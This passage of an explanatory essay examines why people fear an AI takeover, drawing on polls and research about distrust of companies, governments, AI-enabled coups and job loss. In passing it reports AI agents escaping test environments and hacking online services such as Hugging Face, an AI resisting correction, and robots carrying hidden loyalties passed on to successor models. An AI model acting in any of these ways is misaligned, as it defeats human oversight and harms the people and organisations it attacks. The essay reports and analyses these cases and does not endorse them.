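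In Boing Boing (2017), the novelist Cory Doctorow wrote that he, Chiang and Stross all saw corporations as slow AIs. He added that executives project onto computers their fear of the businesses they "nominally command". In Chiang's account, executives fear a machine as ruthless as they are, whereas Doctorow suggests that they have already lost control of their own companies.

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023), a politics professor at Cambridge, extends the comparison to states. He argues that modern states and corporations act in ways that nobody can explain by adding up the thoughts and actions of their members. Both have made people richer and longer-lived, and both could destroy them. However, he notes that neither has yet become entirely independent of its human members, and thinks AI might change this.

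The comparison can also be an argument against fearing AI. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, published by AI Impacts in August 2022, the researcher Katja Grace rewrote the standard case for AI risk to be about companies.

| Step | AI systems | Corporations |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | People will build systems that pursue goals, because such systems are useful | Corporations pursue goals, because doing so pays |
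| Mismatch | Those goals will probably conflict with human ones | A company that only maximizes revenue may profit for a while and then harm society |
| Power | Systems more capable than people will gain control, suddenly or bit by bit | Corporations can do far more than any individual, so they should gain control too |
| Conclusion | The future will very likely be bad | The future should very likely be bad, yet few people think corporations will end humanity |

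Grace agrees that corporations seek power and cause real harm, but thinks people and other organizations keep the harm more or less under control. If the argument is wrong about corporations, it is missing something. She suggests it may overlook that corporations consist of humans who can restrain them, and that they may not be smart or coherent enough to take over. Anyone who relies on such differences has to put them into the argument and show that AI lacks the same limits.

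Grace also imagined AI systems that try to maximize Amazon's market share while mostly obeying the law. In this scenario, people buy far more than they need, but killing everyone is never the best way to increase sales. She thought taking over the world would require so many resources that it would make sense for very few goals, unless AI could do it with far fewer resources than people would need. She concluded that AI is a reasonable thing to worry about but that nobody had shown catastrophe to be overwhelmingly likely.

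Defenders of the argument reply that AI lacks the limits that restrain corporations. Corporations are slow compared with software, yet they often change faster than the law can respond, and Stross expected the law to do even worse against software. An AI company with enough computers could also run a thousand copies of its best model, whereas a company can't duplicate its best engineer overnight.

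The most important difference between corporations and AIs is probably that corporations need human staff, who can refuse to cooperate or tell the newspapers. Suppose that each employee who knows about a terrible plan has a 1 percent chance of exposing it, independently of the others. If 100 employees know, the chance that the plan stays secret is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. If 1,000 know, it is about 0.004 percent.

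Copies of one AI system wouldn't be independent in this way. If they all made the same choice, with a 1 percent chance that they would expose the plan, a thousand copies would keep it secret 99 percent of the time. But uniformity could also help people catch a bad system, since inspectors who learned how one copy behaved would know how the others did. Real copies would have different tasks and information, so they would be less uniform than this. Employees aren't fully independent either, and tobacco companies with thousands of them hid what they knew about cancer for years.

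These replies answer Grace's objection only if AI systems can eventually operate without people. A system that needs technicians to run its data centers and miners to supply its metals has some of the same weaknesses as a corporation.

### What distrust of AI executives shows

In August 2026 CNBC and the polling firm Generation Lab asked more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology executives to act responsibly on AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports that 81 percent did not trust Alex Karp, who runs the surveillance and defense software company Palantir. The figures were 71 percent for Mark Zuckerberg, 70 percent for Elon Musk and 69 percent for Sam Altman. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, with 35 percent trusting him.

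According to TechSpot, 29 percent of respondents trusted Zuckerberg, 30 percent trusted Musk and 31 percent trusted Altman. For each of them, the shares who did and didn't trust him add up to exactly 100 percent, so respondents apparently couldn't answer that they weren't sure. That matters more for Nadella than for Musk, because many young adults probably had no firm opinion of Nadella before the poll. People can also doubt that an executive will act responsibly without hating him, so the poll doesn't establish the hatred described in the headline of Wilkins's article.

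The 74 percent in Quinnipiac's September poll shows that distrust of executives isn't limited to the young. Distrust of AI itself has also grown. In Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026), 36 percent of Americans said in May that they did not trust AI at all, up from 27 percent the previous August. The share who trusted it a lot fell only from 16 to 15 percent, so most of the new distrust came from people who had trusted AI somewhat or a little.

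If Chiang is right, people who say they distrust AI really distrust the companies that make it. But people may instead fear AI itself because they distrust its makers, just as a passenger who distrusts the pilot fears a crash.

Fear of AI could also cause distrust of the companies that make it. TechSpot mentions that an OpenAI model went rogue and hacked several online services, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Someone who heard about this might stop trusting Altman because of what his company's model did. In all of these cases, polls would find that people who fear AI also tend to distrust executives.

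To test whether people who fear an AI takeover mainly fear the companies behind it, researchers could tell respondents that independent engineers had made sure an AI system would always obey its operators, and that the operator was a company they distrusted. Those who were still just as afraid would be afraid mainly of the company. Asking people to imagine the same AI in the hands of someone they trust wouldn't settle the question, because a careful owner would also be less likely to build a dangerous machine.

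### Danger under any owner

Even if what most people fear is companies, AI could still be dangerous for other reasons. Suppose a cooperative of nurses trains a very capable AI system to run hospitals, and it learns goals they didn't intend. If it can resist correction, the nurses' lack of a profit motive will not protect them. Commercial pressure also wasn't the reason the coin-collecting agent missed the coin. Technology can fail badly without capitalists too, as it did when a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986.

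Ownership can affect how likely people are to build an AI that could take over. A company that might lose its market to a rival has more reason to cut testing short than a public laboratory with no competitors. Capitalism could therefore contribute to an AI takeover even if it isn't what people fear about one.

*Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, published on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog in August 2026, counts mixing up facts and falling for stupid tricks as technological problems. It treats who gets the benefits and who pays for the electricity as problems of incentives in a capitalist system. For example, the same AI assistant could give a doctor more time with each patient, or it could let the managers of her practice give her five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors.

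The division is less clear when incentives determine which technical problems get solved. Schneier on Security says the big developers have worked hard to make AI better at using the web and email, but their models still flatter users and answer confidently without good evidence. Flattery is a technical fault, but customers like it, so companies have less reason to remove it.

The same could happen with misalignment. A company will quickly lose customers if its AI deletes their files, so it will try to prevent that. It has much weaker commercial reasons to look for a fault that would appear only if the system gained a great deal of power, particularly if the search would delay a release.

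Even so, solving one kind of problem would not solve the other. A perfectly obedient assistant could still put four doctors out of work. Swiss public institutions have built a model called Apertus using properly licensed data and renewable electricity, but no one could tell from public ownership whether a far more capable successor would pursue the goals those institutions intended.

### How an economy could stop needing people

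*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario that combines the fear of companies with the fear of machines. In it, humanity loses control as businesses replace people with AI whenever it does the job better or more cheaply. This doesn't require a sudden leap in AI's abilities or a system that plots to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues think the economy serves people largely because it needs them as workers and customers. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she usually has money because someone needs her work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the US economy, and workers receive about 60 percent of national income. People also influence companies deliberately, through strikes and boycotts for example, but the researchers think this matters less than the economy's ordinary dependence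 on workers and customers. That dependence is easy to overlook because every modern economy has had it.

If AI replaced most human labor, wages would shrink, and so would this influence. A company that required human approval for every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide in seconds. Young people would have less reason to spend years learning jobs they expected AI to take, so companies would become still more dependent on AI. All this could happen even if each manager acted sensibly and no one wanted the overall result.

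People could lose influence while becoming richer. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. If AI makes the economy ten times larger but the workers' share falls to 12 percent, they receive 120 units, twice as much as before. Yet they now decide how 12 percent of the economy's income is spent, instead of 60 percent. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment and contrast it with absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and materials. If that bidding tripled the price of everything workers buy, their 120 units would buy only as much as 40 used to, a third less than they started with.

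The Denmark test doesn't help much here. Kulveit and colleagues accept that governments might redistribute the gains or pay everyone a basic income, but they see this as one way people could prosper while losing influence. A basic income would protect people from poverty, but it wouldn't make the economy depend on them. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that voters could easily stop the process, because companies that had grown rich by replacing workers could spend the money on influencing politicians and public opinion.

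One objection is that profits would still go to human shareholders. If so, the result might be rule by wealthy owners, which is closer to what Chiang fears than to an AI takeover. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI could work too fast and on too large a scale for owners to supervise, leaving them with legal rights over companies they no longer understood. Whether owners lost control in this way would depend on how much they delegated. Shareholders already leave most decisions to managers they rarely meet, but they can still sell their shares or replace the board.

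The forecast also depends on how far AI progresses. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, finds that these scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stopped while companies still needed people for much of their work, those people would keep some of their bargaining power.

Kulveit and colleagues don't claim that this scenario explains public fear, and few poll respondents are likely to have heard of it. But it makes the common habit of mixing fears about AI with complaints about the people who run AI companies look less confused. The woman who told YouGov's interviewer about AI that writes its own code, and then immediately complained about Musk and Altman, may have been describing two parts of the same problem.

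## Fear of governments and of rule by a few

Governments can imprison people and send them to war, whereas companies have lesser powers, such as firing people or raising prices. Some people who say they fear AI domination may fear officials who would use AI to dominate them, rather than AI itself.

### How AI could strengthen a ruler

Watching a whole population used to take an enormous staff. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time employees in a country of roughly 16 million people, and it still couldn't listen to everyone. If each citizen spent an hour a day on calls and letters, and an officer could check eight hours' worth in a shift, checking everything would take two million officers, an eighth of the population. If software could do the same work for ten cents per hour of material, checking everything would cost $1.6 million a day, which many governments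 could afford.

AI could make other kinds of coercion easier too. Police could match faces from street cameras against a list of protesters, and a ministry could send each voter different propaganda. Drones could make a war less politically damaging for a government, because it would lose machines instead of soldiers and face fewer grieving families.

Rulers who need many people to carry out their orders are also limited because those people can refuse. When hardliners tried to seize the Soviet government in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. Robots built to obey the plotters would have attacked. Someone who fears that rulers will use AI this way could tell a pollster that they fear AI dominating humans, even if the machines they have in mind are obedient.

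People worry about such uses. In March, Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that Americans were also concerned about AI's use in politics and the military. Among the possible harms Anthropic listed, more people worried about surveillance than about AI going rogue.

### What Americans told the Chapman survey

The Chapman University Survey of American Fears, which began in 2014, asks people how afraid they are of dozens of things, from sharks to nuclear war. It ranks each fear by the share of people who are "afraid" or "very afraid". *Survey of American Fears Methods Report* (Rapoport, Kline and Enterline, 2025) describes how the polling firm SSRS ran the 2025 survey, which was online and in English only. SSRS invited 1,999 members of a panel recruited mostly from randomly chosen addresses, and kept 1,015 completed questionnaires, for a margin of error of 3.6 percentage points. The response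 rate was about 2 percent, counting everyone who declined to join the panel. Weighting can correct for differences in age or education between the people who answered and those who didn't, but not for every difference between them.

In Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2025* (2025), 52.7 percent of respondents feared government tracking of their personal data, 50.7 percent feared corporate tracking and 49.2 percent feared AI replacing people in the workforce. These figures are too close to suggest that Americans fear government tracking much more than corporate tracking, or either much more than automation. Only 25.9 percent feared technology they didn't understand, about half as many as feared government tracking. However, the question about government tracking didn't mention AI.

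The researchers added separate questions about AI's effects for 2026, according to Ayhan's *Yapay Zekâ Kaygısı Amerikalıların En Büyük Korkuları Arasına İlk Kez Girdi!*, a Turkish account of the results. They surveyed 1,221 adults online in April. The 2026 figures below come from a Japanese report, カラパイア's *アメリカ人が恐れるものトップ10、AIへの不安が初めてランクイン* (2026).

| Fear | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupt government officials | 69.1% (1st) | 61.1% (1st) |
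| US involvement in another world war | 55.3% (6th) | 58.0% (2nd) |
| AI harming the political process | Not asked | 51.9% (3rd) |
| A loved one becoming seriously ill | 58.9% (2nd) | 51.8% (4th) |
| AI hurting the economy | Not asked | 49.7% (7th) |
| Government tracking of personal data | 52.7% (10th) | 48.9% (8th) |
| AI replacing people at work | 49.2% (17th) | Outside the top ten |

Marketplace's *Americans increasingly fear AI, new survey finds* (2026) places fear of AI replacing people at work in the top 25 fears on the 2026 list. It wasn't in the top ten, so its share can't have been higher than the 47.3 percent for the tenth fear, a terrorist attack.

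News reports emphasized the ranking. Tangermann (2026) based the headline *Americans Are Officially More Scared of AI Than a Loved One Getting Cancer* on a difference of a tenth of a percentage point, which is far too small to mean anything in a survey of this size. The arrival of AI in the top ten is also weak evidence that fear of it grew, since nobody had asked these questions before. Of the eight fears in the 2026 top ten that weren't about AI, seven had lower percentages than a year earlier, and only fear of a world war had risen. With the same percentages in 2025, fear of AI's harm to politics (51.9 percent) would have ranked 13th, and fear of its harm to the economy (49.7 percent) would have ranked 17th.

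Third place is still high, but "harming the political process" may not mean oppression by the state. A respondent could have been thinking of a fake video of a candidate, which endangers democratic government. Christopher Bader, the sociologist who founded the survey, said that Americans were concerned about AI's potential effects on the political system, the economy and their jobs. Few of these concerns depend on a dictator taking power.

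Corrupt officials have been the top fear in eleven surveys in a row. In Chapman University (2025), the sociologist Steven Pfaff attributes this to a perception that money has distorted politics and that powerful interests get their way at the public's expense. This isn't quite fear of an all-powerful state, and people who fear officials because companies can buy them have much in common with people who fear the companies.

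Among people who used AI at least weekly, 46 percent were afraid of what it would do to politics, compared with 55 percent of people who never used it. The researchers couldn't tell whether using AI had reassured people or calmer people were more willing to use it.

### How a few people could seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the most detailed argument for fearing rule by a few. It argues that AI more capable than humans could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country, including an established democracy. Even dictators depend on soldiers to fight, civil servants to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. If AI could do all of this, a would-be ruler would no longer need these people's support.

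A leader could exploit this by replacing officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to that leader alone. A president might order military robots to obey the president personally, and present this as a precaution against mutiny. If the president then ordered the arrest of Congress, American soldiers would have a reason to refuse, because they swear to defend the constitution, but the robots would not.

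Without commanding any soldiers, the head of an AI company could build hidden loyalties into the AI systems of robots that an army later buys. The robots would pass security tests and follow their officers' orders for years, until the company's head told them to turn on the government. If AI systems were by then designing their own successors, they could pass a hidden loyalty to the next generation without anyone inserting it again.

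The remaining danger Davidson and colleagues describe is that a few executives or officials might have exclusive access to AI far better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, breaking into computers and persuading people. They could build up power for months by means that looked legal, while legislators with much weaker AI struggled to work out what was happening.

None of this requires a misaligned AI. Openly loyal robots are useful to a president only if they do what the president wants, and exclusive access to an AI helps people only if the AI serves them. Hidden loyalties are harder to classify, because the robots would be pursuing goals that the army using them didn't intend but that the person who planted the loyalty did.

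Such a coup could still turn into an AI takeover. The plotters would have to trust AI with weapons, and they would have removed the soldiers and officials who might have stopped it if it misbehaved. If the AI had goals of its own, the new rulers would be nearly as helpless as everyone else. People who fear a dictator with AI and people who fear AI itself therefore have some reason to oppose the same projects.

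To reduce the danger, Davidson and colleagues recommend testing AI for hidden loyalties, giving several institutions access to the strongest systems, and buying AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers. Using several suppliers would make a coup less likely. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that someone has planted a hidden loyalty in any one supplier's robots. An army that buys all its robots from one company faces that 5 percent risk. If it instead buys a third from each of three companies, and a coup needs two-thirds of the robots, at least two companies' robots must be compromised. The chance of that is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 percent, and the compromised robots would also have to be loyal to the same person. The benefit would shrink if all three companies built their robots on the same underlying model.

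The argument has weak points. It assumes that AI can replace nearly everyone a ruler needs, but a strike by human mechanics could ground a drone fleet that still relies on them. Needing human help hasn't always restrained rulers much either, since the Stasi had little trouble finding staff. AI might also make coups harder, because a robot designed to refuse illegal orders can't be bribed and has no family to threaten, so it could be more dependable than a frightened conscript. That would depend largely on who decides which orders the robots refuse and whether anyone else can check.

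Few members of the public have read *AI-Enabled Coups*, but people can distrust their rulers without reading about coups. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52 percent worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity than about autonomous agents. Quinnipiac didn't specify which humans, so some respondents may have had presidents or generals in mind, but they may equally have been thinking of terrorists or scammers.

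### Whether distrust of government predicts the fear

If fear of the state produces much of the fear of AI takeover, people who distrust the government should fear a takeover more than people who trust it. The best test would be to ask the same people about their trust in government and their fear of a takeover. The Chapman survey comes close, because its respondents rate their fear of corrupt officials, government tracking and several dangers from AI. But the AI dangers that Marketplace lists are harm to politics, the economy, the environment, jobs and relationships, not AI taking control. The survey could therefore show whether people who fear corrupt officials also fear government tracking, but not whether they fear a takeover.

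The change of president in January 2025 provides a rougher test, because it changed which party's supporters trusted the government more. AP-NORC (2026) found that the share of Republicans with at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies rose from 26 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in 2026, while the share of Democrats fell from 72 percent to 41 percent. If distrust of government makes people worry about AI, Democrats should have become more worried relative to Republicans.

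Republicans had been more likely than Democrats to feel more concerned than excited about AI since 2021. By June 2025 the parties were level, at 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats, according to a Pew survey reported in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* found that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

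This is suggestive, but Pew and YouGov asked different questions, both about AI in general. Democrats may also have become more negative about AI because a president they dislike promoted it, or because of its effect on the environment, without fearing that the government would use it against them.

Other trends fit the explanation poorly. Pew Research Center recorded a jump in concern about AI in 2023, in the middle of one president's term. Chapman University's *The Complete List of Fears 2024* (2024) put fear of corrupt officials at 65.2 percent. That figure rose to 69.1 percent the next year and then dropped by eight points in 2026, while Pew's measure of concern about AI hardly moved.

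Even a strong correlation between distrust of government and fear of an AI takeover would be hard to interpret, because some people are suspicious of nearly everything. In 2025 the Chapman researchers asked Americans about a government cover-up of "the South Dakota Crash", an event the researchers had made up, and 43 percent believed that the government was concealing what it knew. Someone who believes in that cover-up may well suspect AI too, without one suspicion causing the other. General suspicion could also explain Zhao and colleagues' finding that people who believe in plots by AI usually believe in plots by its users.

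A better survey would measure general suspicion separately, then ask how much people fear AI surveillance, an AI-assisted coup and AI that no human controls. If distrust of government predicted fear of surveillance and a coup but not of uncontrolled AI, fear of the state would explain only part of what people mean by AI domination.

### Distrusting the government and wanting it to regulate

Most Americans want the government to do more to regulate AI, which people who feared the state above all might be expected to oppose. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a survey of 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, 65 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent said it had done too much. Among those who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83 percent said too little. Asked whether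 the federal government or the states should take the lead, 52 percent chose the federal government.

Americans don't have much confidence in the people who would write the rules for AI. An NBC News survey reported by Smith (2026) in *Poll* found voters didn't think either party was handling AI policy well. In the AP-NORC study, 46 percent of adults were extremely or very concerned that the federal government would tamper directly with election outcomes, and only 44 percent had at least moderate trust in information from federal agencies. If the other 56 percent have less trust than that, and 65 percent want more regulation, then at least 21 percent of Americans distrust the agencies but want the government to do more. This minimum is rough because the figures come from different surveys conducted months apart.

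People can hold both views consistently. A shopkeeper who thinks the local police are corrupt will probably still call them during a burglary, because nobody else will come. If Pfaff is right that people fear corrupt officials because of money in politics, those people have a reason to want limits on the companies that have the money. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards, which may have appealed to people who trust neither companies nor officials.

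The differences between the parties fit less well with the idea that people mainly fear the state. Democrats trusted federal information a little less than Republicans did in 2026, yet 77 percent of them said the government had done too little about AI, compared with 53 percent of Republicans. Many Democrats may have been criticizing the administration for leaving companies alone. If so, they would be more afraid of unregulated companies than of how officials might use regulation.

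"Regulation" can also mean very different things. Requiring companies to submit their models to outside testers would give officials little help in seizing power, but moving the most capable AI into a government laboratory, and keeping it from everyone else, would give a few officials the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues warn about. Someone who fears the government could consistently tell Annenberg's pollsters that it has done too little, support outside testing, and strongly oppose the laboratory.

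## Loss of work and of human standing

People can lose control of their lives because nobody needs them any more, even if no official or executive sets out to rule them. According to this explanation, fear of AI domination grows out of more personal losses. Ron Theusch, the truck driver, worries first about his job. If he lost it, he would also lose his bargaining power, since a company whose trucks drive themselves can ignore a threat to stop driving. If machines could eventually do everything he can do, he might also doubt that there was anything special about being human. People who talk about AI taking over would then be describing these losses as losses for the whole species.

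If this is right, the people who feel such losses most keenly should also be the most afraid of a takeover.

### Realistic and symbolic threat

Psychologists who study relations between groups distinguish realistic threats from symbolic ones. A realistic threat is a threat to a group's safety, jobs or other resources. A symbolic threat, or identity threat, is a threat to a group's values or its sense of being distinct. Townspeople perceive a realistic threat if they expect newcomers to take their jobs, and a symbolic one if they expect newcomers to change the town's values.

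Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, applied the distinction to robots. They measured realistic threat with statements about job losses and danger to human safety, and identity threat with statements such as the claim that advances in robotics are "threatening to human uniqueness". Among 311 Americans, the two scores correlated at 0.65, so people who perceived more of one threat tended to perceive more of the other.

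The distinction is useful for comparing practical losses with the loss of human specialness, but less useful for tracing a path from unemployment to takeover. The realistic scale adds those two together, so someone who fears only for their job could get the same score as someone who fears only killer robots.

### Robots that seem too human

The idea that people defend human distinctiveness has some experimental support. In *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016) showed 182 Italians pictures of one robot each. The robot was either a machine on wheels or legs, a humanoid with a head and limbs but visible metal parts, or an android built to look exactly like a person. Participants then rated four statements from 1 to 7. One was "I think the robot will soon control humans", and the others were about misuse, damage to human relationships and the value of human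 existence.

The average rating was 2.19 for the mechanical robots, 2.62 for the humanoids and 3.23 for the androids. How human the robots looked accounted for the difference. Participants also saw more of a mind in the androids, but that didn't account for it. In a second study, 51 psychology students rated all three types for damage and for how far each blurred the boundary between people and machines. Androids scored 4.47 for blurring and 4.16 for damage, compared with 1.73 and 2.78 for the mechanical robots. The blurring was associated with part of the extra damage that students expected from androids.

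The damage score included a statement about control, so this comes unusually close to testing whether threatened distinctiveness makes people expect domination. Ferrari and colleagues found a similar pattern for each of the four statements. But the ratings were low. In the first study, even the androids scored below the midpoint of 4, so the typical participant disagreed that they would do such damage. The students' answers also can't show that blurring caused the worry, since people who already found androids sinister may have been more likely to agree with any complaint about them.

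Yogeeswaran and colleagues varied both how robots looked and what participants were told they could do. Participants watched a four-minute video, made to look like a documentary, that included an interview with either an android or NAO, a small humanoid robot that is clearly a machine. Some heard that the new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, while others heard only that the robots could do these things. Everyone then rated the threat from robots in general on a 1-to-7 scale.

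| Robot in the video | What participants heard | Realistic threat | Identity threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | It outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Android | It can do the tasks | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| Humanoid | It outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| Humanoid | It can do the tasks | 4.49 | 3.74 |

Only a robot that looked human and was said to outperform people raised either threat. Hearing that the humanoid could outperform people made no clear difference, perhaps because people are used to machines that lift more than they can or win at chess. If appearance matters this much, the results may not apply to the AI systems people now use, such as chatbots, which have no body.

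Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017), in *Can we control it?*, varied the robots' independence instead. Americans watched a video of robots performing various tasks, which presented the robots either as able to disregard human commands or as able only to follow them. Those who saw the robots that could disregard commands perceived more realistic threat and more identity threat from robots in general, disliked robots more and were more opposed to robotics research. Both kinds of threat helped to explain the dislike and the opposition, but realistic threat was often the stronger factor. That counts against the idea that wounded human pride is the main source of the fear, though a robot that ignores commands is an obvious danger to safety even if it threatens no one's job.

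### Threats from current AI

Experiments from the chatbot era have seldom separated realistic from symbolic threats. Pauketat and colleagues, for example, asked about harm from AI without distinguishing the two. Their description of an independent assistant did not affect support for bans on advanced AI, whereas the robot video did affect support for restrictions.

Research on AI at work usually measures smaller losses. *Work Design and Multidimensional AI Threat as Predictors of Workplace AI Adoption* (2026) treats fear of replacement as one part of the threat, alongside reduced control, diminished expertise and lower professional standing. An accountant could keep her job and salary yet find that colleagues no longer brought her difficult questions. *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025) asked people to imagine getting help, sometimes unrequested, from ChatGPT or a colleague,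 and measured how threatened they felt. Unwanted advice might well hurt someone's pride, but that is very different from fearing that AI will rule humanity.

Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes and found that almost none of the empirical ones covered artificial general intelligence. Researchers therefore know much more about how people react to AI in hospitals and offices than about how those reactions relate to fear of a takeover.

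### How many people expect to lose work

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79 percent of Americans said AI would reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Only 6 percent expected an increase, according to Semafor. The share expecting losses rose most among adults under 30, from 62 to 75 percent, and those aged 45 to 59, from 75 to 84 percent.

Other wordings produce lower figures. In *Peeling the AI Anxiety Onion*, the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, asked whether AI threatened to "significantly reduce the availability or quality of jobs". Forty-two percent said it did, 28 percent called it an opportunity to improve jobs, and 24 percent expected little effect either way.

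People are less worried about their own jobs than about jobs in general. *The State of AI* describes a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 US adults in June 2026, in which 53 percent worried that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. *What is Work For?* (Jacobs, 2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in the United States, Britain, Denmark and India, with support from Google DeepMind, where Jacobs works. Thirty-seven percent of workers thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their own job within ten years, including 40 percent of white-collar workers and 29 percent of manual and service workers.

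The survey also provides a rough version of Ted Chiang's Denmark test. Among workers in the four countries, Danes, who have a strong safety net, were the least afraid that AI would replace them personally. Chiang would predict this, but four countries are too few to show that the safety net is the reason.

### What people lose besides pay

If job loss feeds a fear of domination, it probably does so through lost standing as well as lost income. Jacobs tried to measure how much work is worth to people apart from the money. The survey asked workers whether they would quit in return for a guaranteed income, starting at 60 percent of their salary and rising in steps to 120 percent. In the model behind the question, the smallest acceptable offer is

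*T* = *M* + (*N*₁ − *N*₀)/*α*

where *M* is the salary, *N*₁ is the value of everything else the job provides, such as purpose, company and status, *N*₀ is the value of the same things outside the job, and *α* is the value of an extra dollar. Someone who earns $50,000 and would quit for $40,000 has a last term of minus $10,000. Apart from the pay, this person would rather be out of the job than in it.

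Slightly more than half of workers would quit in exchange for 80 percent of their salary or less, and about three-quarters would do so for their full salary. One in five refused even 120 percent. So most people don't seem attached enough to their current job for losing it on full pay to feel like a catastrophe. But choosing to leave is different from being replaced. A nurse who loses her job to a machine learns that the hospital didn't need her, which she wouldn't have learned by retiring early while it still wanted her to stay.

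Some evidence suggests this matters politically. In the British part of the survey, workers who valued their jobs for purpose, company or status showed the steepest rise in the belief that the political system is rigged when they expected AI to harm work in their industry. That belief is closer to a feeling of being dominated than worry about pay is, but it concerns people in power rather than AI. Jacobs also cautions that the results don't establish cause.

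### Whether the same people fear both

For this explanation to hold, people must have both fears more often than they would by chance. If 53 percent of adults worry about jobs in their household and 73 percent about human survival, at least 26 percent must have both worries, and 39 percent would have both if the two were unrelated. Showing that the overlap is larger than 39 percent requires answers to both questions from the same respondents.

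The longest-running polls do not include a question about an AI takeover. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* (2026) tracks two YouGov surveys, updated twice a year. In one, working adults say how worried they are that their work could be automated within their lifetime. In the other, Americans say whether they think robots will ever surpass human intelligence. Comparing the results could show whether the two beliefs rise and fall together.

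Liang and Lee's 2015 survey asked the same people about their fears of robots and of unemployment. The correlation between the two was modest, at 0.23, and no higher than the correlation between fear of robots and fear of loneliness. Both correlations may simply reflect that some people are more fearful in general.

Jacobs measured personal and societal worries separately, and workers with more of one did not always have more of the other. Workers who valued their jobs mainly for status were more worried than most about their own jobs but less worried about AI's effects on society. Those who worked mainly for pay were the most pessimistic about society. The societal questions covered the economy, jobs, politics and the country in general, but not loss of human control.

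*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) comes closer. Participants answered questions about loss of human control to AI and the replacement of human workers, both before and after receiving a briefing packet. The study was designed to test the effect of describing AI in human terms, but the answers could also be used to check whether people who expect AI to replace doctors and teachers also expect humans to lose control of it.

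### A shared cause

Even a strong correlation between fear of losing work and fear of an AI takeover would not by itself show that one causes the other, because both may follow from a belief that AI is becoming very capable. A system that could do any office job might also be able to outwit the people supervising it, so someone who believes such systems are coming could fear for both their job and humanity.

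Suppose that belief in AI's capability has a correlation of 0.5 with job fear and 0.5 with takeover fear, and that nothing else connects them. The two fears would then have a correlation of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which is about what Liang and Lee found. Researchers who measured all three could calculate the link that remains among people with similar beliefs about AI:

(*r* − *ab*) / √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

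Here *r* is the correlation between the two fears, and *a* and *b* are their correlations with belief in capability. If *r* is 0.23 and both *a* and *b* are 0.5, the result is −0.03, so the link disappears. If *a* and *b* are 0.3, the result is 0.15, so most of the link remains.

*Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024) gives the objection some support. Students who had taken a computer science class on AI tended to expect AI to exceed human abilities sooner, and were more likely to agree that the risk of extinction should be a global priority. They presumably had better job prospects than most people. However, students who already took AI seriously may have been more likely to choose the class. Asked about their biggest concerns, survey respondents gave 44 answers about job loss and 9 about extinction.

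Other evidence suggests that people don't fear for jobs only because they believe AI is capable. Gallup found that Americans still think AI performs worse than people at every task it asked about, including driving and giving medical advice, although the gap has narrowed on several of them. Most still expect AI to eliminate jobs. They may be thinking of future systems, or they may assume that employers will accept worse work if it is done cheaply enough. In the second case, people can fear for jobs without believing that AI is especially capable, and a mediocre system is unlikely to take over.

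The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how forecasts about AI affect people's fears for their jobs. They randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to forecasts that transformative AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's summary, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about their jobs but hardly changed when they expected the losses to happen. The experiment therefore can't show how much job fear depends on beliefs about when the losses will come.

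People can also become more worried about humanity without facing a new threat to their livelihood. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which accounts of existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about AI's current harms. So people can fear a takeover without losing a job or expecting to. General pessimism could be another shared cause, since EIG found that a set of pessimistic beliefs helped to explain who was anxious about AI.

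If job loss does make some people fear a takeover, they may have come to that fear through reasoning. A translator who loses her work to a program learns something about what such programs can do, and may sensibly expect more from later ones than she did before. But she learns much less about whether they would escape human control.

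## Warnings from experts and companies

Since 2023, many people who build and study AI systems have said publicly that these systems could escape human control. In the summer of 2026, several companies also disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and broken into other organizations' computers. The simplest explanation of the fear is that the public believed these warnings and disclosures.

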